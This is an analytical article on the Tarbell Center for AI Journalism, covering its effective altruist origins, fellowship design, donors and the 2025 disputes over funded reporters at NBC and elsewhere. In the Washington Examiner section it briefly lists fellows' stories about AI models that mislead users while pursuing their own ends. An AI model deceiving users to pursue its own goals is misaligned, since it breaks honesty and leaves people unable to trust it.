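# The Tarbell Fellowship and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: rationale, funding and criticism

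## Why the fellowship was founded, 2022 to 2024

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence and pays them while they work in established newsrooms. It also makes grants for reporting, gives senior writers paid time for longer projects, and publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI. The center grew out of the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme that opened to applicants in September 2022. The fellowship is named after Ida Tarbell, whose investigation of John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil ran monthly in McClure's magazine from 1902 to 1904. PBS describes her as the leading "muckraker", Theodore Roosevelt's word for the investigative reporters of the day.

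The fellowship began inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members favour large problems that few other people work on. They have long prioritised global poverty, factory farming and existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), and many of them think advanced AI is the most serious existential risk. EA overlaps with the AI safety movement, a separate group of researchers, donors and campaigners who want to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The AI safety movement was small when the fellowship started. In late 2023 Training for Good, the organisation that then ran the programme, estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on catastrophic AI risk.

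Much of the money in both movements comes from the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy classified a grant for the fellowship as part of its work to build the community of people who focus on global catastrophic risks. That classification reflects the donor's aim, which fellows and their editors may not have shared.

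### The founding

Cillian Crosson started the fellowship without a background in journalism. He had studied mathematics and English literature in Dublin and taught in a primary school before he joined the 2021 incubator of Charity Entrepreneurship, an EA organisation that helps people start charities. He left the incubator with a $175,000 seed grant and a new nonprofit, Training for Good, which he co-founded with Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson.

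Training for Good set out to fix a shortage within EA, where money for the movement's causes had grown faster than the number of people working on them. In their launch announcement that autumn, the founders counted more than 6,000 committed members of the movement, most of them under 35, many of whom were struggling to use their skills. The founders spent a year trying about seven programmes, including a course in grantmaking and salary negotiation for people who wanted to donate more, and then closed six. They kept a fellowship that had placed seven people in European think tanks to work on technology policy.

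The Tarbell Fellowship was an attempt to repeat that success in another career. In November 2022 Training for Good explained that it was looking for careers with high potential impact and few ways in, and that policy and journalism both fitted. It added that running such programmes well did not seem to require expertise in those careers. The idea started from a gap in where EA's members worked, and a detailed diagnosis of what newsrooms lacked came later.

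Sources date the fellowship's start to either 2022 or 2023. On 2 September 2022, Cillian Crosson and Training for Good invited applications for a year that would begin on 1 March 2023 (*Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*, 2022). The project therefore dates from 2022 and its first cohort from 2023.

More than 950 people applied. Crosson later wrote that seven became fellows, but a funding application that Tarbell posted around the end of 2023 on Manifund, a site where charities seek grants, lists "5 full-time fellows". Seven people probably got places and five took them up full time, since both accounts list the same five placements: three at TIME, one at Coda and one freelancing for the New Yorker. The application gives first names for four of the fellows. TIME had hired Anna, who expected to cover global development, and Semafor had hired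 Mathias, who expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. Yasmin had a forthcoming New Yorker piece on intimate partner violence. Of these four, only Will, who had philanthropic funding, planned to focus on risks from AI.

The programme's focus narrowed to AI over time. The first call named global poverty and existential risks, and Training for Good's November update added animal welfare. In August 2023 Training for Good described its focus as careers in policy and journalism "that reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and from 2024 the fellowship supported only reporters covering AI. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 probably contributed to this change.

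Late in 2023, the parent organisation advertised for a director to take its policy fellowship into a new body, Talos. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* describes the resulting split into Talos Network and Tarbell. By July 2024, Tarbell was hiring under that name alone, with residencies under way and grants about to start. Crosson wanted it to match the Pulitzer Center, a large funder of reporting, in size and prestige by 2029.

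The legal separation took longer. One donation page describes Tarbell as still operating as Training for Good through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its tax-exempt status. Another page, which appears to be later, lists the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as an independent charity. An account with that name joined the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in January 2025, so the full name was probably in use by then, though the account could have been renamed later.

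### The theory of change

The fellowship's theory of change is its account of how its work leads to the result it wants. Crosson gave the fullest early version in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, his call for the second cohort, posted on the EA Forum in September 2023. He argued that people who worry about AI risk rarely become journalists, and that if some of them get training and a newsroom job, they will understand the technology better than most reporters do. They can then lead the public debate, draw attention to policy proposals and hold AI companies to account. The center later stated the final step, that people with better information make better decisions.

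In effective altruism, the claim that journalism is a neglected career is an argument about where one more person makes the most difference. Training for Good compared the movement's members to a portfolio that should be spread across careers, because returns diminish as more people enter one career, nobody knows for certain which careers are best, and different work suits different people. On that view, a movement with plenty of aspiring researchers and hardly any reporters should want more reporters.

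Although people worried about AI had neglected journalism, technology desks already had reporters. The argument for recruiting worried people therefore works only if their worry, or the knowledge that tends to come with it, changes what they write. Their stories would have to differ from those of a curious reporter with the same training but no view on AI risk. Such a difference would justify recruiting them, but it would not remove the suspicion that the programme puts a point of view into newsrooms.

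The 950 applications suggest that entry-level jobs were scarcer than willing people, as Training for Good had said, but they do not settle the matter, since the 2022 call was not specifically about AI. A better test would estimate what fellows would have done without the programme. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 profile, *Training for Good*, an outside review of the fellowship was planned for March 2024. It would follow a review estimating how far the policy fellowship had changed its fellows' careers.

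Effective altruists had already debated the value of journalism. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, a podcast episode from the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, Piper, a journalist at Vox, responded to sceptics' objection that general coverage of catastrophic risks may do nothing to reduce them. She gave the example of someone who decides to work on AI safety, whose family and friends will think the job sounds important if they have read about the issue, rather than like a strange Silicon Valley obsession. This effect is plausible but indirect and hard to measure.

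The next claim, that trained reporters understand AI better, is the easiest to check. In 2024, fellows took an eight-week remote course in AI governance and technical fundamentals, at about ten hours a week, before they started work. The assumption is that this much study improves their published stories. To test this, experts could count the errors in stories by fellows and by their desk colleagues, with the bylines removed. If fellows made as many errors as their colleagues, the claim would be false.

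The closest thing to such evidence is a comment that Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, left under a 2025 fundraising page. Several fellows had interviewed Hobbhahn, who said they had read the papers, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. This account is first-hand and specific, but it comes from one source inside the AI safety movement, who recommended a $10,000 donation in the same comment. It also does not show whether the fellows did well because of the course or because the programme selected good applicants.

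On that page the Tarbell Center also describes how reporting could influence AI companies and officials. AI companies have published voluntary safety policies that no regulator enforces, so a reporter who notices a breach may be the only check. Investigations can expose lobbying. A reporter who knows the field can recognise an incident that gives early warning of a worse one. This argument assumes that editors will run such stories and that companies or officials will respond to them. If no company changed its conduct and no lawmaker asked a question after a long run of well-read stories, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

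Holding companies to account is ordinary reporting, whatever the reporter believes. Driving "engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards", as Crosson put it in the 2023 call, is different because somebody has to decide which proposals deserve attention. Crosson did not say whether reporters would choose them for their news value, which would be harmless, or for their potential to reduce AI risk, which would be advocacy.

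The same ambiguity affects the last link, from information to decisions. Idealist's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a profile in the center's own words, says society should have the information it needs to find the best path, without specifying that path. The 2023 incubator profile named a more specific outcome, that the journalists would "encourage the adoption of effective regulation". Excellent reporting that persuaded legislators that the risks were smaller than they had feared, and that new rules could wait, would succeed by the center's standard but would seem to fail by the incubator's. Both versions assume that decision-makers lack knowledge more than they lack motive. That assumption would be wrong if well-informed officials made the same decisions as badly informed ones.

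Tarbell made some testable forecasts. In its Manifund application, it gave a 60% chance that, five years on, at least one in five of the 2024 fellows would be working at an outlet with more than 5 million monthly readers and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI. It also gave a 70% chance that a pilot to help a wider group of writers place articles would lead to at least three pieces in outlets that size within six months. These targets are modest, and meeting them would not show whether the journalism changed a policy or a company's behaviour, which is the part of the theory that donors concerned about AI risk presumably care about most.

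### How the wording changed

In 2022 journalists and effective altruists saw much the same description of the fellowship. NYU Journalism's *Tarbell Fellow* (2022), a listing for students, shares the EA Forum's description of a programme for journalists "intent on improving the world". Ogar (2022), in *Tarbell Fellowship 2023 for Early-career Journalists (up to $50,000)*, reposted for a general audience a version that listed factory farming and existential risk among humanity's key challenges. Two months later Training for Good told Forum readers that its journalists could encourage good policies, hold the powerful accountable and "inspire readers to take specific high-impact actions". The 2023 call no longer included the last aim, the most openly activist of the three.

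In its Forum call for 2025, the Tarbell Fellowship repeated the lines about a neglected career, policy proposals and safety standards, and described its ideal applicants as people "concerned about the potential risks" of advanced AI. In the call for 2026, posted in November 2025, it kept the specific policy proposals but dropped the lines about a neglected career and safety standards. It now wanted people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology.

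Advertisements aimed at journalists changed too. One for the 2025 fellowship still had a sentence from the original 2022 call, which said graduates would bring their "impact-focused perspective" to major newsrooms around the globe. "Impact-focused" is EA vocabulary for choosing work by how much good it does. Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, the advertisement for 2026, has nearly the same sentence but replaces that phrase with "AI knowledge". In September 2026, Roush (2026) published the next call, *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*, which described the goal as giving newsrooms "the capacity they need" to cover AI.

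A suspicious reader will see an advocacy goal, toned down for a press that would dislike it. The best evidence is that the policy proposals appeared in the Forum call but not in the job advertisement from the same recruiting season. The 2025 fundraising page also supports this reading, because in it the center told donors it wanted every major newsroom to have a team that deeply understood the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI.

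Alternatively, the organisation may have become more journalistic as journalists joined it. None of the three founders of Training for Good had listed newsroom experience. By 2025 the center's partnerships director had spent two decades at Bloomberg, and the editor of Transformer, Shakeel Hashim, had been a news editor at The Economist, though he had also co-founded a group that put reporters in touch with AI safety experts. The Forum text also supports this reading, because the center dropped its appeal to people worried about AI even though Forum readers were the least likely to mind it. This evidence is not conclusive, since critics can read the Forum too.

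The internal reasoning comes mostly from Sawyer Bernath, the center's operations director, who described coming to Tarbell from the EA side. Bernath published *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* on the Forum in October 2025. Crosson had asked for the post but did not review it, and Bernath presented the views as entirely personal, but three weeks later the center recommended it in the call for 2026 as a fuller argument for why journalism matters.

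Bernath wrote that Tarbell is "not an advocacy org" and often funds reporting that its staff disagree with. Bernath reasoned that the staff are probably wrong about some things and would never find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Editors also want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about extinction, so a narrow programme would struggle to place anyone. And if Tarbell filled newsrooms with "x-risk-pilled" journalists, people convinced of existential risk, and had them all write about superintelligence, outsiders would accuse it of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right!" Bernath argued that this would damage the whole cause of reducing existential risk from AI.

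The argument about being wrong is a journalist's argument, and would hold even if nobody were watching. The argument about perception is partly strategic, since it justifies neutrality as good for the cause. The most likely explanation for the changed wording is that both mattered: the founders were still concerned about AI risk, but the center came to believe that reporters free to follow their own stories would serve that concern better than recruits with a message. Bernath acknowledged that the two cultures still conflicted in daily work. Effective altruists consider it honest to say openly that AI might cause human extinction and to choose a career on that basis. Among reporters, doing so "broadcasts my bias", and Bernath was still looking for the right middle ground.

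## How the programme works and who pays for it, 2024 to 2026

### A fellow's year

The fellowship now combines about three months of training with nine months of work in a newsroom. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, the programme's web page, gives the timetable for the year from June 2027 to May 2028. The deadline for applications was 22 November 2026. Candidates take a work test in December or January, then interview with the center in January or February and with newsrooms in February or March. Selection ends in late March. Because newsrooms interview candidates, each host presumably has a say in whom it gets. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes the center's criterion for choosing fellows: "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

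Training starts with a remote course from 7 June to 6 August, with guest lectures and graded assignments. The course is full-time, whereas fellows in 2024 studied for about ten hours a week over eight weeks. At 40 hours a week, the new course would involve more than four times as many hours in total. It also covers the basics of journalism, because the center now invites experts on AI to apply alongside reporters. Fellows then meet for a week of talks and workshops, provisionally from 16 to 20 August, and the center pays for their travel and accommodation.

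The placement runs for nine months, from September to May. The fellow works as a reporter on the host's staff, and the host's editors assign, edit and publish the stories. Tarbell pays the stipend, so a host can gain a reporter without paying a salary. The Tarbell Center allows for an extra year, and in its 2025 fundraiser it reported paying for some of these extensions, which bring a fellow's time at the outlet to 21 months.

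Most places go to people who already have the right to work where the host newsroom is. The center rarely sponsors visas and needs the newsroom's approval to do so. As of September 2026, the partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London and five American cities.

### More fellows, higher pay

The cohort grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Tarbell Center planned to take 20 in 2026, including five senior fellows, though it is unclear whether the cohort reached that size.

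Pay rose too. *Applications open for Tarbell Fellowship Programme 2023* (fundsforNGOs, 2023) reproduced the call for the 2024 cohort, which offered $35,000 to $50,000. By September 2025 the maximum was $70,000. That November, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) offered $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows with at least five years of experience in journalism or AI. For 2027, ordinary fellows will get $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living in the host city. Senior fellows, who now need at least seven years of experience, will get $115,000 to $135,000. These are salaries for established reporters, and the fellowship has moved some way from its original purpose of getting beginners into a first newsroom job.

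Hosts included MIT Technology Review, The Information and TIME in 2024, and The Guardian, Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News in 2025. The center's fundraiser lists placements including Aisha Down at The Guardian, Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post, Nilesh Christopher at the LA Times and Jakub Kraus at Lawfare.

By October 2026 the center's list of partner newsrooms had grown to include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, USA Today, Fortune, TechCrunch, Scientific American, Science, Rest of World, the Seattle Times, the San Francisco Standard, Newcomer and The Wire China. Some of these may have agreed to consider fellows without hosting one in 2026.

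### Smaller grants, residencies and Transformer

The center also funds individual stories through reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000, which go to freelancers or staff reporters whose work will appear in established outlets. *DEADLINE*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice for a round that closed on 12 July 2026, lists six focus areas: frontier AI companies, AI policy and politics, explainers, government and military uses, labour, and China. Earlier grants paid for an investigation of the defence company Anduril, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and POLITICO, and for an MIT Technology Review series on AI's energy use.

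The panel that judges these applications is only partly independent of the center, though Creative Writing News describes it as independent. Its members include editors and writers from outside the center, such as Sharon Weinberger of The Wall Street Journal and Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer, but also Shakeel Hashim, who edits the center's publication.

Nathaniel Popper, a former New York Times technology correspondent, spent six months researching AI on one of the center's residencies and then became an editor at Bloomberg. Yi-Ling Liu covered AI in China on another. Hashim's residency led to a permanent job running Transformer, which had more than 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and a target of 40,000.

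The center has set larger goals as its budget has grown. On an early donation page, it aimed to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029. In its 2025 fundraiser, it increased the goal to 10,000 by 2030.

### The institutional fund

In October 2026 the center began to fund newsrooms directly. In an article for the news site Semafor, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) reported the plan and described the center as "close to the AI safety movement". Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported that the center aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned a $500,000 pilot.

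NPR's "Power and Influence" desk received $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics and money. Another $480,000 went to Machine Gods, a video podcast that Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. The two previously hosted the technology podcast Hard Fork. Newton had helped judge the center's smaller grants before Machine Gods received one of its largest. Nothing suggests that Newton had a role in that decision, but the overlap shows how few people work in this part of journalism.

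Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026. The new grants will usually range from $50,000 to $500,000, but selected projects could receive multimillion-dollar grants, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of Tani's report. The summary puts the center's previous giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure almost certainly excludes fellows' stipends, since stipends for 16 people in 2025 alone would have cost more.

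The center recruits and trains each fellow for a placement with an end date, and an informed reader can tell from the byline which stories Tarbell supported. A desk, by contrast, hires its own people, so a grant to one raises less suspicion that the center is placing like-minded reporters. But the money can support everything the team produces, including stories by reporters who have never dealt with Tarbell. It can also pay for several jobs at once, and the NPR desk's $250,000 would cover two or three ordinary fellows for a year. A team that has hired people because of a grant has good reason to want it renewed, and its editor could become cautious about stories that might annoy the funder, even if nobody asks for caution.

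The center also sets the fund's subject priorities, which include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, policy in the US, UK and EU, AI incidents, China and the labour market. The priorities cover AI's "transformative potential" as well as its dangers. A newsroom can reach its own conclusions on these subjects, but one that wants to cover something else, such as AI in classrooms, has a weaker case for a grant.

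### The independence rules

The center's rules, as Crosson described them in October 2026, come down to four commitments:

- A firewall separates donors from the center's work.
- Another firewall separates the center from the news organisations that receive its money.
- The center names donors who give more than $10,000.
- The center asks partner newsrooms to disclose the financial support they receive.

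The center also says on its website that neither it nor its donors exert editorial control over what fellows produce. It makes the same promise to institutional grantees in the announcement that Roush published, stating that editorial decisions remain "entirely with the recipient newsroom".

The center has publicly promised to maintain both firewalls and to name its donors. It polices itself, and an outsider would struggle to detect a breach of either firewall. The naming of donors is easier to check, because grant databases and donors' own websites often record the same gifts.

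Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose the support they receive but does not require it. As Abu-Fadel describes the request, a newsroom could meet it by naming Tarbell without naming Tarbell's funders. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC went further in a story by a fellow, disclosing both that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that Tarbell was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

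The firewalls protect individual stories, but the center still chooses fellows and subjects, and donors can still choose to fund an organisation whose choices they like. This is true of most philanthropic funding for journalism, and it means a donor could influence how much coverage a subject gets without speaking to an editor.

Transformer needs different rules because no firewall can separate the center from a newsroom it publishes. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the publication's money and that the publication keeps its editorial independence from its funders. It also says that Transformer has some core views but hopes to host a range of opinion beyond them.

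### Where the money comes from

Trace, a database of AI safety grants run by the funding site Manifund, lists $25,993,457 in grants from 11 funders to the center and its predecessor. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of the total. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided another 8%.

| Donor | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy) | 2023 | $999,000 |
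| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy) | by late 2025 | $816,000 |
| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy) | by late 2025 | $2,888,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, two further grants | probably after October 2025 | about $18,398,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, two grants | probably 2024 and 2025 | $1,303,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2026 | $807,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2022 | $593,334 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $150,000 |
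| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | year unclear | $10,543 |
| Six donors through Manifund (since refunded) | 2025 to 2026 | $28,650 |
| **Total in Trace** | | **$25,993,457** |

Open Philanthropy first listed its 2023 grant at $575,000, but a later version of the grant page gives $999,000, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. With that correction, the three grants made before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient come to $4.7 million. The two remaining grants, worth $18 million, therefore make up about 80% of Coefficient's total giving to the center. They probably came after October 2025, because in September 2025 the center was still seeking $6.4 million for its 2026 plans, which would be odd if it had just received $18 million.

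Only part of the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant went to the fellowship. Longterm Wiki, another grants database, describes the grant as a 12-month budget for Training for Good, covering salaries for 4.5 staff and stipends for trainees entering several careers, including journalism.

Trace's total is too low in other respects. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, lists seven donors that Trace leaves out, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Another is ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, which gave $32,000 for a project called Tarbell Voices, according to Longterm Wiki. Coefficient would still be the dominant funder unless the other six gave very large sums.

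Trace also still counts the $28,650 that Tarbell raised through Manifund and returned in September 2026. Tarbell returned the money because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

FLI's share of the center's funding became a point of dispute in October 2025. Without Tallinn's 2026 gift and the two large Coefficient grants, Trace's total for that date is about $6.79 million, and FLI's $150,000 is 2.2% of it. If the two Coefficient grants had arrived by then, the share would be 0.6%. Coefficient was by far the larger donor in either case. It supplies almost nine-tenths of the center's recorded income, so losing it could put the center in serious difficulty. The center's efforts to find other donors have so far done little to reduce this dependence.

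### Evidence of results

The Tarbell Center judges its success mainly by where its fellows end up. In September 2025 it reported that 42% of full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at "leading outlets". The figure leaves out alumni who freelance, those still at their host on a Tarbell-funded extension, and those who have left journalism for other work that the center considers impactful. The sample is probably very small. If the alumni were the five full-time fellows of 2023 and the seven of 2024, 42% is five people out of 12, and one more job would have raised the rate to 50%. Even a much larger sample wouldn't show how many of them would have found such jobs without the programme.

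Three people, all from the AI safety community, have published assessments of the center. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, praised the fellows' accuracy and thought they often wrote better articles than their more senior colleagues. Hobbhahn added that "better" did not mean closer to Hobbhahn's own opinions.

Marcus Abramovitch donated $7,500 through Manifund after speaking to Crosson for about an hour and a half, but was more doubtful. Abramovitch thought Tarbell had done the best work in its field so far, but worried that it wanted to grow too fast and had not been very cost-effective. Abramovitch admitted not having done many calculations.

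Stipends for the planned 2026 cohort of 15 ordinary and five senior fellows would total between $1.35 million and $1.75 million. If 42% of those fellows later got jobs at leading outlets, the center would have spent roughly $160,000 to $210,000 in stipends for each such job, before the cost of training and staff. Some of that money should be counted as paying for journalism, since every fellow also spends nine months reporting. But some fellows would have got the jobs without help, which raises the cost of each additional job. The programme's value for money depends mostly on how many fellows that is, and nobody has published an estimate.

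In a November 2025 guide to charities, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was unsure whether people who want to do this work need fellowships, since technology reporting was already plentiful and growing. Mowshowitz was still favourable overall, calling the center "pretty unique" and reasoning that a small sum per person could help someone get started. That argument has weakened since, because the most an ordinary fellow can receive has risen from $80,000 to $120,000.

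These assessors had reasons to want the center to succeed, and two of them gave or recommended money, so their doubts are more informative than their praise. They judged the center mainly from a potential donor's point of view, and none compared a sample of fellows' stories with other coverage.

No independent evaluation of the fellowship appears to be public, not even the outside review planned for March 2024. The center has the material for a good evaluation, which could follow the candidates who narrowly missed a place and count how many went on to cover AI at a major outlet anyway.

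## The 2025 dispute over funded reporters and an effective altruist agenda

### The NBC News story

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI sent them as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, according to Futurism, which later summarised NBC's findings. A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC story, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, had given money to Tarbell.

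OpenAI complained privately to NBC. The company objected to who had paid the author, not to the reporting, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), which Semafor published on 7 December. NBC then quietly added a note about the link between Tarbell and FLI.

Other reporters' work supports the central facts of NBC's story, though this doesn't settle whether NBC should have told readers about the money at once. On 10 October, Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) covered accusations by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, that OpenAI had used intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California bill on transparency in frontier AI, and had used the Musk case as a pretext. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, added that OpenAI had served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed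 to Encode and the other to Calvin personally.

OpenAI did not deny sending the subpoenas, but it disputed their purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk early on and OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had ties to competitors. He also said the company had not opposed SB 53. Tani's phrase "legal threats" goes further, since a demand for evidence is not a threat to sue. But OpenAI asked another small nonprofit, The Midas Project, about every congressional office it had spoken to, which seems broad for a dispute with Musk.

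Whatever its motives, OpenAI was right that NBC should have disclosed the connection when it published the story. FLI appeared in the story as a target of OpenAI's tactics, and it had helped to fund the organisation that paid the reporter. FLI supplied only about 2% of Tarbell's recorded income at the time, so it probably had no influence on the story, but readers could not judge that without knowing about the funding.

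An ordinary funding note might not have revealed the conflict. Trusting News offers newsrooms a model disclosure that names the grant and the organisation behind a piece of reporting. Here, it would have named Tarbell but not FLI. To catch such a conflict, somebody has to compare Tarbell's donors with the organisations in each story, and the fellow and Tarbell are better placed to do that than a busy editor.

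*Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023), a survey of American funders and newsrooms, found that 72% of for-profit outlets had no written policy on disclosing donors. About a fifth of funders required the newsrooms they supported to disclose the funding, 16% asked for an acknowledgement but, like Tarbell, did not require one, and half had no policy beyond what the law required.

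### The Washington Examiner's review

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published a review of articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and that many articles took angles popular with effective altruists who worry about AI. Its examples included chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centres, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends.

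Only the last of these is distinctive of the AI safety movement. Any technology desk would cover the others, and people who complain about bias and energy use often think effective altruists worry about the wrong risks.

The Examiner gave no counts, so readers cannot tell whether safety and regulation made up a tenth of the fellows' stories or half. It also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have covered the same subjects just as often.

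The review conceded that "a handful" of stories were about positive uses of AI, but added that the same authors often wrote negative ones. Its example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported in October that AI had made a Chinese technology firm's research more efficient and, days later, that flattering chatbots could harm mental health. The fellow appears to have been following the news. The Examiner also cited studies showing that negative headlines attract more readers. Editors therefore have a commercial reason to run negative stories about AI even without Tarbell's funding, which weakens the argument that donors explain the coverage.

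A better review would take all the AI stories that fellows and their desk colleagues published in the same months, remove the bylines and have readers record the topics and the people quoted. Extinction, loss of control and deceptive models would count as distinctive subjects, but deepfakes would not. If fellows covered the distinctive subjects far more often than their colleagues, that would support the Examiner's claim. Editors might still have assigned those stories to fellows because of their training, so the comparison should include what each desk published before its fellow arrived.

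### Semafor's account

Tani described the complaint as part of a wider fight between accelerationists, who want AI to develop with few restrictions, and people who want more guardrails, including effective altruists. Accelerationists and their allies believed that newsrooms were taking free labour and favouring one ideology in return.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that the fellows worked under the outlets' editors, not under Tarbell. None of them would discuss the fellowship on the record. A named editor at one of the outlets could have answered the accusation more convincingly than Tarbell, because the host editors know who assigns the stories.

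Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. That is a fair reply to doubts about the findings, but it does not answer the complaint about disclosure. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions. Bajekal was previously executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four fellows. An unnamed media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

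Tani was worried about public trust in the media, which was at a record low, and thought editors should hesitate before taking on reporters paid by an outside group "with an ideological point of view" to cover such a big story. The fellows had nevertheless produced real scoops, and some of their stories were positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tani also asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

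Semafor hosted a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this but did not explain it, so it is not evidence for either side.

The worry about trust may be overstated. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a review of academic research, cites a survey in which American adults considered journalism funded by foundations much more trustworthy than journalism funded by advertising. People might answer differently if asked about a funder with a stake in the subject of the story.

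### Influence without editorial control

These replies all concern who controls the stories, but a stronger objection doesn't depend on donors interfering with them. *Foundation funding and the boundaries of journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) distinguishes operational autonomy, which is journalists' control over their daily work, from allocative autonomy, which is the power to set a newsroom's goals and decide where its resources go. Tarbell's firewalls protect operational autonomy, but donors could respect them completely and still affect how newsrooms allocate their resources, in at least four ways.

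Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on education and technology, argued that Tarbell "has already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners". Downes named only FLI as Tarbell's funder, but his argument does not depend on who the donor is. Tarbell's call for 2026 refers to "transformative" AI, and people who already expect AI to transform society are more likely to answer such a call, even if Tarbell ignores ideology when it chooses among applicants.

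Tarbell's best reply is that newsrooms interview the candidates too. A host can turn down a zealot, but it can choose only from the people Tarbell puts forward. Investigative Journalism for Europe (IJ4EU), a donor-funded grant scheme, has a stronger safeguard. Independent juries choose its projects, and neither the donors nor the organisations that run the scheme have a say. *Funding Without Strings* (2025), a study of its grants from 2020 to 2022, credits it with supporting more than 150 investigations, so juries can work on a fairly large scale. Choosing a project is easier than choosing a colleague, but Tarbell could still let a panel of outside editors pick its finalists. Researchers could test whether selection favours a point of view by surveying applicants about AI risk at the start, then comparing the answers of successful candidates with those of rejected candidates who did equally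 well on the work test.

Anyone who designs a course on AI must choose which risks to emphasise and which experts to invite, and fellows may later use the guest lecturers as regular sources. Tarbell's surroundings could affect those choices. Bernath wrote in 2025 that its London office was at LISA, a centre for AI safety research.

The reply is that reporters need technical knowledge to question AI companies, and that people who study how models fail are well placed to teach it. A fellow who understands their research can also challenge it. If Tarbell published its syllabus and list of lecturers, outsiders could check whether fellows quote those lecturers more often than other reporters on the same desk do. Quoting them often would not prove bias, since they may be the leading experts, but it would be a bad sign if fellows rarely quoted anyone who disagreed with the lecturers.

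The Examiner's best evidence is that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it did not pay. When an outlet cuts staff reporters and keeps a donor-funded one who covers AI, the donor has affected the balance of its coverage, even if every story is fair.

Editors can reply that AI is a huge story they would cover more if they could afford to, and that turning the fellow away would not have saved anyone else's job. What hosts do after the subsidy ends would help settle this. If they keep paying for the post, Tarbell has helped them do something they already wanted to do. If AI coverage falls back whenever a fellow leaves, Tarbell was probably setting priorities that the newsroom did not share or could not afford.

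The same question applies to the center's reporting grants. *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026) includes a call for reporting that "tracks the influences shaping AI policy". Coefficient's spending on AI policy would fit that description. Tarbell could fund an investigation of its donors to show that its priorities do not protect them.

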